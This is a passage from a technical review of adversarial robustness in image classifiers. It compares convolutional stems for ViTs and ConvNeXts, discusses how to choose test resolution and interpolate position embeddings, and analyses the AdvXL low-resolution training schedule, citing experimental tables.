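| ViT-S stem | FLOPs (billions) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchStem | 4.61 | 65.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| 48 / 96 / 192 / 384 | 4.99 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
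| 48 / 48 / 48 / 384 | 4.71 | 64.8 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| 48 (7 × 7) / 384 (7 × 7) | 4.78 | 64.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |
| 48 (7 × 7) / 96 / 192 / 384 (no downsampling) | 4.84 | 64.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 | 32.6 |
| 48 (7 × 7) / 96 (7 × 7) / 192 / 384 (last two without downsampling) | 4.81 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

Every convolutional stem has between 45.3% and 46.4% robust accuracy under ℓ2. The stems with 7 × 7 kernels do best under ℓ1, 5 to 6 points above the standard ConvStem, but lose 3 to 4 points under ℓ∞. A ViT-S therefore doesn't need small kernels to be robust to the unseen norms.

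Channel width mostly affects ℓ∞ and clean accuracy. Narrowing the middle layers of the standard stem cuts its extra FLOPs from 8% to 2%. It lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 2.2 points under ℓ∞ and 1.0 under ℓ2, while ℓ1 robust accuracy rises slightly. Singh and colleagues chose the widest design because they mainly wanted robustness to the ℓ∞ attack. Someone who cares more about unseen attacks could reasonably choose another.

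For the ConvNeXt-B, copying the two-layer stem changed none of the robust accuracies by more than 0.4 points. Adding a third layer, which increases the number of channels without downsampling, brought the ℓ2 gain to 1.6 points.

#### Evidence from ResNets

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the first layer of a ResNet-50 and trained the models with a low-compute form of adversarial training. They tested on all 50,000 validation images, but with only 10 steps of PGD at 4/255, so the scores are not comparable with AutoAttack figures.

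| ResNet-50 first layer | Clean | ℓ∞ (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| Original convolution, pooling step replaced by later downsampling | 57.1 | 33.1 |
| 4 × 4 patches, stride 4 | 55.4 | 31.7 |
| 4 × 4 kernel, stride 3 | 55.8 | 32.4 |
| 4 × 4 kernel, stride 2 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| 4 × 4 kernel, stride 1 | 56.7 | 33.2 |

Robust accuracy rises with each increase in overlap, by 1.5 points in total. The sampling error is only about 0.2 points per score, so the trend is real. The gain may come from the finer grid that a smaller stride leaves after the first layer, rather than from the overlap itself. Singh and colleagues' 7/4 stem, which keeps the grid fixed, gained nothing under ℓ∞. Peng and colleagues also found that widening the original layer from 64 to 96 channels gained 1.5 points, as much as the full increase in overlap, while adding only 0.01 million parameters.

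They did not test unseen norms, where the ConvStem has its largest effect. In the ResNet conversion by Croce and Hein described earlier, ℓ2 robustness rose sharply when non-overlapping patches replaced a 7 × 7 convolution. Convolutional stems behave very differently from one another, so this need not contradict the ConvStem result. In Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, stems that begin with a 7 × 7 convolution were also among the weakest under ℓ2.

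We know of no 2025 or 2026 paper that repeats the matched ConvStem comparison for adversarially trained ViTs, though one may exist. The evidence for large gains on unseen norms therefore comes from one research group, with one run per setting.

### Token count or the first linear map

In the ViT-S results, ℓ2 robust accuracy changed by 13 points while the token count stayed at 196, so token count is not the only factor that affects robust accuracy. None of these experiments varies the token count, so they do not show that it is unimportant.

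The evidence that the size of the first linear map affects robustness is mixed. The gains are largest under ℓ2 and ℓ1, where the argument about perturbations spreading inside a patch gives no reason to expect any. Among the ConvNeXt-T stems with two stride-2 layers, those with fewer colour values per first filter have higher ℓ2 robustness. But the PatchStem, which has 48 values per filter, scores below the 5 × 5 stem, which has 75. In the ViT-S, first filters with 27 and 147 values give the same ℓ2 score.

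For the ViT-S, a simpler description fits all six rows. The PatchStem shrinks the grid by a factor of 16 in one linear step, and every stem that does this in two or more steps gains at least 8 points under ℓ2. Nobody has explained why this helps, or why a ViT-B gains much less from it. Singh and colleagues list the cause of the ConvStem's boost under unseen norms as an open question.

### Why convolutions hurt normally trained ViTs

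*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports a seemingly contrary result. Its normally trained ViT-B/16 has 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001. A hybrid that feeds ResNet-50 features into the same transformer has higher clean accuracy (84.0% against 75.7%), but only 27.7% accuracy under the same attack.

The paper's explanation is that convolutional blocks learn fine, high-frequency patterns that help classification but are easy to disturb. In the high-frequency test described earlier, the hybrid kept 7.3% accuracy, compared with 33.4% for the plain ViT. When the perturbation contained only low frequencies, the hybrid did better, with 79.0% against the plain ViT's 55.8%.

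Both findings can hold, mainly because the training differs. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile. Adversarial training raises the loss when the network relies on fragile patterns, so a ConvStem can learn filters that are hard for an attacker to exploit. Singh and colleagues' models with random starting weights support this reading, because the ConvStem helped them without any clean training.

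The convolutional parts also differ in size. The ConvStem has four or five layers, while Xiao and colleagues count 40 in the ResNet hybrid of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. They note that in ordinary training the ConvStem outperformed a plain ViT but the hybrid did not. A direct test would attack normally trained ViTs with and without the ConvStem at small radii, without any adversarial training.

A ConvStem chosen for its adversarial robustness may not help with everyday image corruption such as blur or noise. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tested patch stems of different sizes in normally trained convolutional networks, holding FLOPs roughly constant. In one network, moving from 4- to 16-pixel patches cut the error on corrupted ImageNet images from 51.2% to 44.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. More elaborate stems raised clean accuracy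 but added little robustness to corruption.

### Fitting and pretraining a ConvStem

Singh and colleagues' procedure, outlined earlier, transfers to any ViT with 16-pixel patches:

1. Build four 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 and one pixel of padding, add normalisation and a GELU after each, and finish with a 1 × 1 convolution. For a ViT-S, use 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels. For a ViT-M or ViT-B, keep the first three widths and change the last to the token width, 512 or 768.
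2. Check that a 224-pixel image still yields a 14 × 14 grid. Three stride-2 layers match P = 8 and five match P = 32. A model with 14-pixel patches needs a layer with stride 7, because 14 = 2 × 7, and none of the ablations covers such a stem.
3. Load the pretrained weights for everything except the stem. The position embeddings fit without interpolation because the grid is the same.
4. Train the whole network on clean images with heavy augmentation (RandAugment, CutMix, MixUp and random erasing). Singh and colleagues used 100 epochs for small models and 50 for larger ones.
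5. Start adversarial training from the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy.
6. Choose the final adversarially trained checkpoint on images outside the test set. Singh and colleagues set aside 4,000 for this.

A team short of compute can skip step 4, the clean training, for a ViT-S. With an untrained stem and 50 epochs of adversarial training, the standard design reached robust accuracies of 43.3% under ℓ∞, 46.3% under ℓ2 and 27.0% under ℓ1. With 100 epochs of clean training first, it reached 44.0%, 47.1% and 25.9%. Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points, but the changes in robust accuracy are about the size of the sampling error, so the clean training cannot explain the ConvStem's lead over the PatchStem. For the ConvNeXt-T, clean training raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered ℓ1 robust accuracy by 3.1 points.

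To measure the ConvStem's effect, one should also give the PatchStem model the same clean training. The fairest control is to give the PatchStem new random weights and retrain it as in step 4, which Singh and colleagues did for InternImage. Removing one transformer block from the ConvStem model, as Xiao and colleagues do, also equalises the FLOPs.

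## Choosing the test resolution

A ViT trained on 224-pixel images can classify 256- or 288-pixel images with almost the same weights, so the test resolution can be chosen after training. Singh and colleagues tested eight adversarially trained ImageNet models above their training resolution, and all eight gained ℓ∞ robust accuracy, typically about one percentage point, even though theory and several experiments suggest that larger images are easier to attack.

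### Why more pixels should help an attacker

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, asked how much a small perturbation can raise the loss L. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can raise it by

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (∇L · δ) = ε · ‖∇L‖₁

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. As in the single-token bound, the attacker reaches this maximum by following the signs. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the ℓ1 norm of the gradient changes with d, the number of colour values.

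Take a network with one output neuron o, connected linearly to all d values. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 1/d, so that the output has the same spread whatever the input size. A typical weight then has a magnitude of about 1/√d, and

‖∇o‖₁ ≈ d · (1/√d) = √d

As the image grows, the clean output stays the same size, but the change an attacker can make to it grows with √d, where d is the number of input values. For a square colour image with side R, √d equals √3 · R, so vulnerability should rise in proportion to R. If this held exactly, a radius of 4/255 at 288 pixels would do as much damage as 5.1/255 at 224.

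Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of any depth at initialisation. The proof assumes independent weights with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. They did not cover residual connections, which every ViT has, but they expect the principle to extend to such networks. The growth also appears under ℓ2 and ℓ1 if the radius scales with the image as described earlier, but it disappears at a fixed ℓ2 radius.

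### Tests on trained networks

The proof doesn't directly apply to a trained model, because training changes the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained separate convolutional networks for each size at several strengths of PGD training. All the networks had the same number of parameters.

With weak PGD training, the gradient norm and vulnerability still grew with √d. Stronger PGD training weakened this dependence until it no longer held, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. Networks with the same clean accuracy were about equally vulnerable at all four input sizes. Adversarial training seems to have taught them to ignore the extra pixels, which held no new information.

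The result has two weaknesses. The test attack had a radius of 0.08% of the pixel range, about 0.2/255, a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, and this gap grew with √d, so the protection carried over only partly to new images.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized images from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and used no adversarial training. Under most of their attacks, robustness first rose and then fell as input size increased. They suspect that the networks overfitted the smallest images.

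### The 2026 study from 64 to 400 pixels

The broadest recent evidence against high resolution comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so the larger versions contain real detail. The three datasets are VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (images from 10 AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

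Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues first checked an older theoretical argument that adversarial examples result from geometry rather than from the network. If each class of images spread smoothly over the space of all possible images, then in high dimensions almost every image would lie close to one that the classifier labels differently. They estimated the volume that each class occupies at 32 to 96 pixels and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of colour values. Real classes are so concentrated that the theoretical lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, which makes it uninformative.

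They then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of dataset, resolution, architecture and training regime. There were four architectures and four regimes. The regimes were ordinary training, two defences that clean up the input (JPEG compression and denoising), and adversarial training.

Some of the models were adversarially trained in an unusual way. The ℓ2 attack had no effective radius limit and stopped as soon as the prediction changed, and training mixed the resulting images with clean ones. Training therefore never required a model to resist every perturbation within a fixed radius. If a high-resolution model is easier to fool at the start of training, this procedure also trains it on smaller perturbations.

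Robustness here is the smallest mean squared change that fooled the model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts this figure into two more familiar quantities for the most robust model at each resolution. Adversarial training produced that model in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels.

| Dataset | Size of the perturbation | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
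| Food-30 | Root-mean-square change per value | 4.5/255 | 3.1/255 | 2.4/255 | 1.9/255 |
| | Total ℓ2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| VegSeed | Root-mean-square change per value | 6.6/255 | 2.6/255 | 2.2/255 | 1.7/255 |
| | Total ℓ2 norm | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| ResynthDB | Root-mean-square change per value | 2.2/255 | 1.6/255 | 0.6/255 | 0.4/255 |
| | Total ℓ2 norm | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

As resolution rises, the change per value falls at every step on every dataset, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples get easier to construct. The √d rule predicts a 6.25-fold fall from 64 to 400 pixels, but the measured falls are 2.4- to 4.8-fold. The total ℓ2 norm is larger at 400 pixels than at 64 on all three datasets, so the 400-pixel models would look more robust under a fixed ℓ2 radius.

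One of the four architectures puts a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP ViT and always resizes its input to 224 pixels, so the ViT processes the same number of tokens at all four resolutions. After adversarial training on Food-30, the change per input value needed to fool this model fell 2.2-fold between 64 and 400 pixels, about as much as for the ResNet-50. Token count can't explain the extra vulnerability, which probably comes from the finer patterns that an attacker can draw on a larger original image.

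The study's main limitation for choosing a test resolution is that it trained and tested each network at a single resolution. It compares different networks, so it provides little evidence about how a given network responds to larger images.

Two comparisons of pretrained models also favour small inputs, but neither is strong evidence. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) ranked 1,174 pretrained models and found that those with 224-pixel inputs kept their rank under random Gaussian noise better than those with 384-pixel inputs. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared chatbots that use a 224- or 336-pixel CLIP image encoder. Under Auto-PGD at 4/255, the captioning score fell from 116 to 87 at 224 pixels and from 119 to 30 at 336.

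The 336-pixel model scored only 19 under plain PGD, so Auto-PGD, normally the stronger attack, had not found the worst case. The high score at 224 pixels is also suspicious, because CLIP encoders without adversarial training usually have almost no accuracy at this radius.

### One model at 192 to 384 pixels

Singh and colleagues took models trained only at 224 pixels and tested them at resolutions from 192 to 384 without any fine-tuning. Every model had its highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy at 256 or 288. The table gives the AutoAttack results at each model's best resolution, with gains over 224 pixels in brackets.

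| Model | Best R | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust gain expected from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 256 | 69.9 (+0.7) | 44.2 (+0.2) | +0.4 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 288 | 73.7 (+1.2) | 49.3 (+1.2) | +0.8 |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 256 | 76.6 (+0.3) | 55.8 (+1.1) | +0.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 288 | 71.2 (+2.2) | 46.4 (+2.2) | +1.4 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 288 | 72.3 (+2.1) | 48.1 (+2.2) | +1.4 |
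| ConvNeXt-T | 256 | 72.4 (0.0) | 49.4 (+0.8) | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 288 | 74.8 (+1.9) | 50.8 (+1.3) | +1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 256 | 76.9 (+1.0) | 57.3 (+1.2) | +0.7 |

The last column, explained below, is calculated from their figures. The plain ViT-S gained almost nothing, while the two ViTs with a ConvStem gained 1.2 and 1.1 points, close to the detection limit calculated earlier.

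Large ViTs and ConvNeXts trained for only 50 epochs also peaked at 256 pixels with either stem, though Singh and colleagues tested them on just 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues' 320-pixel ConvNeXt-L gained 1.7 points under ℓ∞, which is consistent with these results.

At 224 pixels, the ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy is 12.3 points lower at a radius of 6/255 than at 4/255. Under the √d rule, 4/255 at 288 pixels should act like 5.1/255 at 224. Robust accuracy should therefore have dropped by about 7 points at 288 pixels, but it rose by 1.1 points.

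#### Interpolating position embeddings

A ConvNeXt accepts a larger image without any change. A ViT needs more position embeddings, because a 288-pixel image with 16-pixel patches has an 18 × 18 grid of tokens instead of 14 × 14. The usual procedure is:

1. Set aside the class token's embedding, which has no place in the grid.
2. Arrange the other 196 embeddings in their 14 × 14 grid. Each of the 384 or 768 entries now forms a small image of 14 × 14 numbers.
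3. Resize each of these small images to 18 × 18.
4. Flatten the grid back into a sequence of 324 embeddings and put the class token's embedding at the front.

With centred coordinates, row i of the new grid (counting from 0) takes its value from position

u = (i + ½) · 14/18 − ½

in the old one. Row 9, for example, falls at 6.89, so linear interpolation mixes 11% of old row 6 with 89% of old row 7. Most implementations use bicubic interpolation, which draws on four rows. Edge rows fall slightly outside the old grid and need clamping.

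The test resolution should be a multiple of the patch size, since otherwise the model drops a strip of pixels or raises an error. Interpolating the position embeddings does not depend on the image, so one can do it once, before the attack starts, and the attacker's gradients pass through the model as usual.

Interpolated position embeddings are blends of their neighbours, and a blend of two different vectors is shorter than the two are on average. The network never saw such embeddings in training, which could reduce accuracy. The Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which also uses 16-pixel patches but has no position embeddings, gained 2.2 points, while the plain ViT-S gained 0.2. This is consistent with interpolation slightly reducing accuracy. But the ViT-S with a ConvStem interpolates its embeddings in the same way and gained 1.2 points, so interpolation cannot explain the whole difference.

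### Larger radii reverse the gain

Singh and colleagues repeated the test for the ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem at several radii. It had trained at 4/255 and 224 pixels.

| ε | R = 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
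| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

The 320-pixel input gains 1.5 points over 224 at a radius of 2/255 but loses 2.5 points at 8/255. The best resolution under attack is 256 or 288 at every radius, but going above the best resolution loses more points as the radius grows. These results are for a convolutional network, and a ViT may behave differently.

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar reversal for a ResNet-18 tested on ImageNet images of 56, 112 and 224 pixels with two defences that clean up the input. Larger inputs held up better at small perturbation radii, but their accuracy fell more steeply at large ones. One of the defences still worked best at 224 pixels at every radius.

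### How both sets of results can hold

The √d argument describes networks initialised or trained separately for each input size, so it may not apply when only the test resolution changes and the weights stay fixed. Suppose a classifier averages the outputs of N tokens and each output depends only on its own patch. The gradient at each pixel then contains a factor of 1/N. Summing the absolute values over N patches cancels this factor, so ‖∇L‖₁ stays about the same however many tokens there are. A ViT's tokens mix, which complicates the argument, but its attention weights also sum to one. Measuring ‖∇L‖₁ for one model at several test resolutions would check this rough argument in minutes.

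#### Clean accuracy

A model cannot be robust on an image it gets wrong without an attack, so higher clean accuracy leaves room for higher robust accuracy. Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that the model still gets right under attack. If that share stayed at its 224-pixel value, the gain in robust accuracy would equal the share multiplied by the gain in clean accuracy, which gives an estimate of how much clean accuracy contributes.

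The last column of the table of eight models gives this estimate. Added up over the eight models, it accounts for about 60% of the robust gain. It explains all of the gain for the ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem and very little for the ViT-B, whose clean accuracy barely changed. The estimate is probably too high, since images that a model gets right only at the higher resolution tend to be borderline cases that are easy to attack.

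The same calculation for the ConvNeXt-B shows how the radius matters. The figures are the percentage of correctly classified images that survive.

| ε | R = 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| 4/255 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| 6/255 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| 8/255 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 38.4 | 36.1 |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, raising the resolution above 224 pixels has almost no effect on survival, and nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, survival drops by 4 points between 224 and 320 pixels, which outweighs the gain in clean accuracy.

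This also partly reconciles the results of Singh and colleagues with the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The 2026 study counts only correctly classified images, so gains in clean accuracy don't affect its measure. It also uses the perturbation size at which 90% of those images have failed, and high resolution does worst at large perturbations in the ConvNeXt-B test too. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues included clean errors, they noted that the higher-resolution models could have better overall accuracy at very small perturbations.

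#### Object size

Higher test resolution may also help because it corrects a mismatch between training and test images. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, traced this mismatch to the standard way of cropping. In training, the crop covers a random part of the photograph, from 8% to 100% of its area, and the software then resizes it to 224 pixels. Small crops make objects look large. At test time, the crop covers most of the photograph, so the same object looks smaller. They calculated the average ratio:

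(size at test) / (size in training) ≈ 0.80

Matching the sizes requires a test resolution about 1/0.80 = 1.25 times the training resolution. For a model trained at 224 pixels, that is 280 pixels, which is between the two values where robust accuracy peaked.

In a test of the object-size explanation, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. The decline has a separate cause, which is that the network's last pooling layer averages over more positions on a larger image, changing the distribution of values that the classifier receives. The position of the peak fits the object-size explanation well, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation under attack or for adversarially trained ViTs.

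#### Real detail and extra pixels

A larger test image can contain detail that the 224-pixel version lost, or it can just be an enlargement of that version. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the only test of this difference under attack. They built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels and trained networks on the originals and on shrunken versions. With PGD training, the originals gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels, size made no difference to that trade-off. Extra pixels therefore seem to help an adversarially trained network only if they add new detail. These networks were convolutional, and each was tested at the resolution it was trained on.

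*Spread Too Thin* (2026) compares the clean accuracy of ViTs on enlarged crops with their accuracy on images resized from the original photographs. The ViTs were trained at 224 and 256 pixels.

| Trained at | Tested at | Enlarged crop | From the original | Value of real detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 224 | 81.2 | 81.2 | none |
| 224 | 320 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 0.7 |
| 224 | 448 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 2.0 |
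| 256 | 256 | 83.5 | 83.5 | none |
| 256 | 368 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 512 | 79.1 | 81.0 | 1.9 |

Real detail helps, but at 320 pixels it only just offsets the harm from the unfamiliar token count. That harm is related to attention dilution, in which attention must divide its weight among more tokens. A correction to the attention that needs no training added 0.15 points for original images at 320 pixels and 11.6 points at 896, where clean accuracy had fallen to 56.5%. Attention dilution therefore matters little in the range where robust accuracy peaks, at least for clean images.

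#### Adversarial training

All eight models that gained robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels had been adversarially trained at a fixed radius. On enlarged CIFAR-10, PGD training also removed the dependence on image size. Adversarial training may be what makes higher test resolution safe, but there is no control group to confirm this, since normally trained models have almost no robust accuracy to gain or lose at 4/255.

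The adversarially trained models in the 2026 study became easier to fool at higher resolution, possibly because their training had no fixed radius. Training one architecture with and without a fixed radius, at the same resolutions, would show whether that is the reason.

#### An experiment to separate the causes

Four evaluations of one adversarially trained ViT-B/16 would separate the effects of object size, detail and pixel count. This assumes the common preprocessing, which resizes the image's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224 pixels.

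| Version | Input | Tokens | Object size | New detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard 224-pixel crop | 196 | 1.00 | no |
| B | Version A enlarged to 288 pixels | 324 | 1.29 | no |
| C | Shorter side resized to 329, central 288 cut out | 324 | 1.29 | yes |
| D | Shorter side resized to 329, central 224 cut out | 196 | 1.29 | yes |

In each case, the attacker perturbs the final input within 4/255. If the gain comes from object size, B, C and D should all beat A. If it comes from detail, C should beat B. D gives the attacker no extra pixels, so if D beats C, that would suggest that the additional pixels or tokens do harm. D also cuts off the edges of the photograph, so its clean accuracy needs checking first.

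### A procedure for choosing the test resolution

The likely gain is about one point for a ViT with a ConvStem and possibly nothing for a plain ViT-S, so the search should stay small.

1. List the multiples of P from the training resolution up to about 1.5 times that value. For a ViT-B/16 trained at 224, these run from 224 to 336 in steps of 16. Start with 224, 256, 288 and 320.
2. Resize each image from the original photograph and keep the ratio between the resized side and the crop constant. Otherwise the larger test image also shows a different part of the scene.
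3. Interpolate the position embeddings for each resolution and check that the result at the training resolution matches the original model exactly.
4. Measure clean accuracy on all candidates and drop those that score below the training resolution.
5. Pick 5,000 images outside the final test set. ImageNet has 45,000 validation images that RobustBench does not use, provided they played no part in training decisions.
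6. Run a light attack, such as the shortened Auto-PGD described earlier, on the remaining candidates. Test at the intended radius and at 1.5 times that radius.
7. Take the smallest resolution whose robust accuracy is within one paired standard error of the best. A 288-pixel input has 65% more patches than a 224-pixel one, and a gain too small to measure isn't worth that.
8. Run the full AutoAttack at the chosen resolution and at the training resolution, on the same final images, and report both.

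The training resolution is the default unless another candidate clearly beats it. Fine-tuning at a higher resolution is a separate option with its own drawbacks.

### Signs that the resolution is too high

- Clean accuracy has passed its peak. In the ConvNeXt-B test, clean accuracy was highest at 288 pixels, while robust accuracy at 4/255 was already flat between 256 and 288. Rising clean accuracy alone is not a reason to go higher.
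- The share of correctly classified images that survive the attack is lower than at the training resolution. Clean accuracy is then hiding a loss of robustness.
- The gain disappears or turns negative at 1.5 or 2 times the intended radius. This matters most if the real attacker might exceed the radius used for testing.
- The preprocessing enlarges many photographs. A common ImageNet size is 500 × 375 pixels, so with the usual crop a test resolution above about 328 adds pixels without detail.
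- Robust accuracy falls by more at the new resolution than at the old one when the attack gets more steps. The light attack was then flattering the larger input.

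## Choosing the training resolution

Raising the training resolution adds tokens to every attack step, while raising only the test resolution adds no training compute. Robust ImageNet models are usually trained at 224 pixels throughout. Wang and colleagues' method, AdvXL, instead does almost all of its training at 84 pixels and switches to larger images at the end. Its largest model, a ViT-g/14, has a robust accuracy of 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, 11.4 points above the best earlier ImageNet result.

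### The AdvXL schedule

The two largest AdvXL models use 14-pixel patches and train in three stages. The last two columns show the number of images multiplied by the tokens per image.

| R | Grid | N | Images processed | Attack steps | Tokens processed | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6 × 6 | 36 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 184.3 billion | 93.2% |
| 224 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 38.4 million | 3 | 9.8 billion | 5.0% |
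| 336 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 6.4 million | 3 | 3.7 billion | 1.9% |

At 224 pixels, the 5.12 billion images of the first stage would need 256/36 ≈ 7.1 times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that training without their compute-saving measures would take about 20 times the compute. They seem to assume 336-pixel images and three attack steps throughout. This would raise the token count 16-fold and require four passes through the network per image instead of three (one per attack step and one for the weight update), which gives a factor of about 21.

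The 84-pixel stage goes through DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, about four times. The captions replace class labels. A frozen CLIP text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and training moves the attacked image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The two later stages amount to 30 and 5 epochs of ImageNet.

The paper gives the step sizes of the training attacks but not their radius ε at each stage. By default, the attack takes one step of 4/255 before fine-tuning and three steps of the same size during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues test at ε = 4/255, so they probably trained at that radius in every stage, but anyone reproducing the schedule should confirm this.

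The final models have the following accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The fixed radii discussed earlier probably raise the ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores. The ViT-g/14 took 60% more compute than the ViT-H/14 for a 1.2-point gain under ℓ∞, which is close to the smallest difference detectable with 5,000 images.

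Before the 336-pixel stage, the ViT-H/14 had a clean accuracy of 83.3% and a robust accuracy of 68.2% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack would probably have given a lower number, so the last stage seems to have added at least 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Some of that gain may come from testing on larger images, which often adds about a point without fine-tuning. The stage increased total compute by less than 3%, so it was worth running either way.

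### What low resolution loses and fine-tuning repairs

Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch on ImageNet to measure how much robust accuracy is lost when the first stage of training uses less compute. The first stage lasted 200 epochs and used a one-step attack. To reduce compute, they either shrank the image or kept it at 224 pixels and dropped some of the patches, either at random or all except one large block. They then fine-tuned every model briefly at 224 pixels with a three-step attack, and measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

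| First stage | Tokens | First-stage compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 196 | 1.0× | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| 160 pixels | 100 | 0.5× | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| 112 pixels | 49 | 0.25× | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 96 pixels | 36 | 0.18× | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| Half the patches, random | 98 | 0.5× | 72.0 | 51.9 |
| Half the patches, one block | 98 | 0.5× | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| A quarter of the patches, random | 49 | 0.25× | 67.3 | 46.5 |
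| A quarter of the patches, one block | 49 | 0.25× | 70.6 | 49.3 |

Shrinking the image works better than dropping patches at every token count. With 49 tokens, the 112-pixel model is 6.0 points more robust than the one trained on random patches, presumably because a small image still shows the whole object.

The saving over the whole run is smaller than the compute column suggests, because every model gets the same fine-tuning, at 196 tokens with three attack steps. A first stage at 112 pixels cuts total compute to about 40%, not the 25% in the column. AdvXL gets closer to the full saving because its first stage is so long.

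A 96-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 36 tokens, the same number as AdvXL's 84-pixel images with 14-pixel patches. In this ablation, using 36 tokens lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points compared with training at 224 pixels throughout. Nobody has run that comparison on 5.12 billion images, so we don't know how much the 84-pixel stage reduced the largest models' robustness.

The low-resolution models are much less robust before fine-tuning:

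| First stage | Clean, before → after | Robust, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 160 pixels | 74.4 → 74.7 | 43.2 → 53.9 |
| 112 pixels | 68.5 → 73.0 | 39.3 → 52.5 |

At 160 pixels, almost all of the clean accuracy carries over to the final model, but robust accuracy is 10.7 points too low. This could be because the first stage never trains the network against the finest patterns that fit on a 224-pixel image, or because it uses only one attack step.

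The attack-step ablation suggests that the weak attack matters less than the low resolution. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 112-pixel model at full resolution with one attack step instead of three, its robust accuracy reached 50.6%, which recovered 11.3 of the 13.2 points. Two more steps added 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0. Extra steps in the first stage barely changed the final model's robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps.

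Resolution is probably not the whole explanation either. The 224-pixel models discussed earlier lost little or no robustness at 288 or 320 pixels, so moving from 160 to 224 should not by itself lower robustness by 10 points. The paper also doesn't give the test resolution for the models without fine-tuning. Training at 112 pixels with three steps, then testing at both 112 and 224 before any fine-tuning, would separate the two effects.

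Longer low-resolution training is a poor substitute for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that it gave much worse results for the same compute.

### Model size, data and schedule

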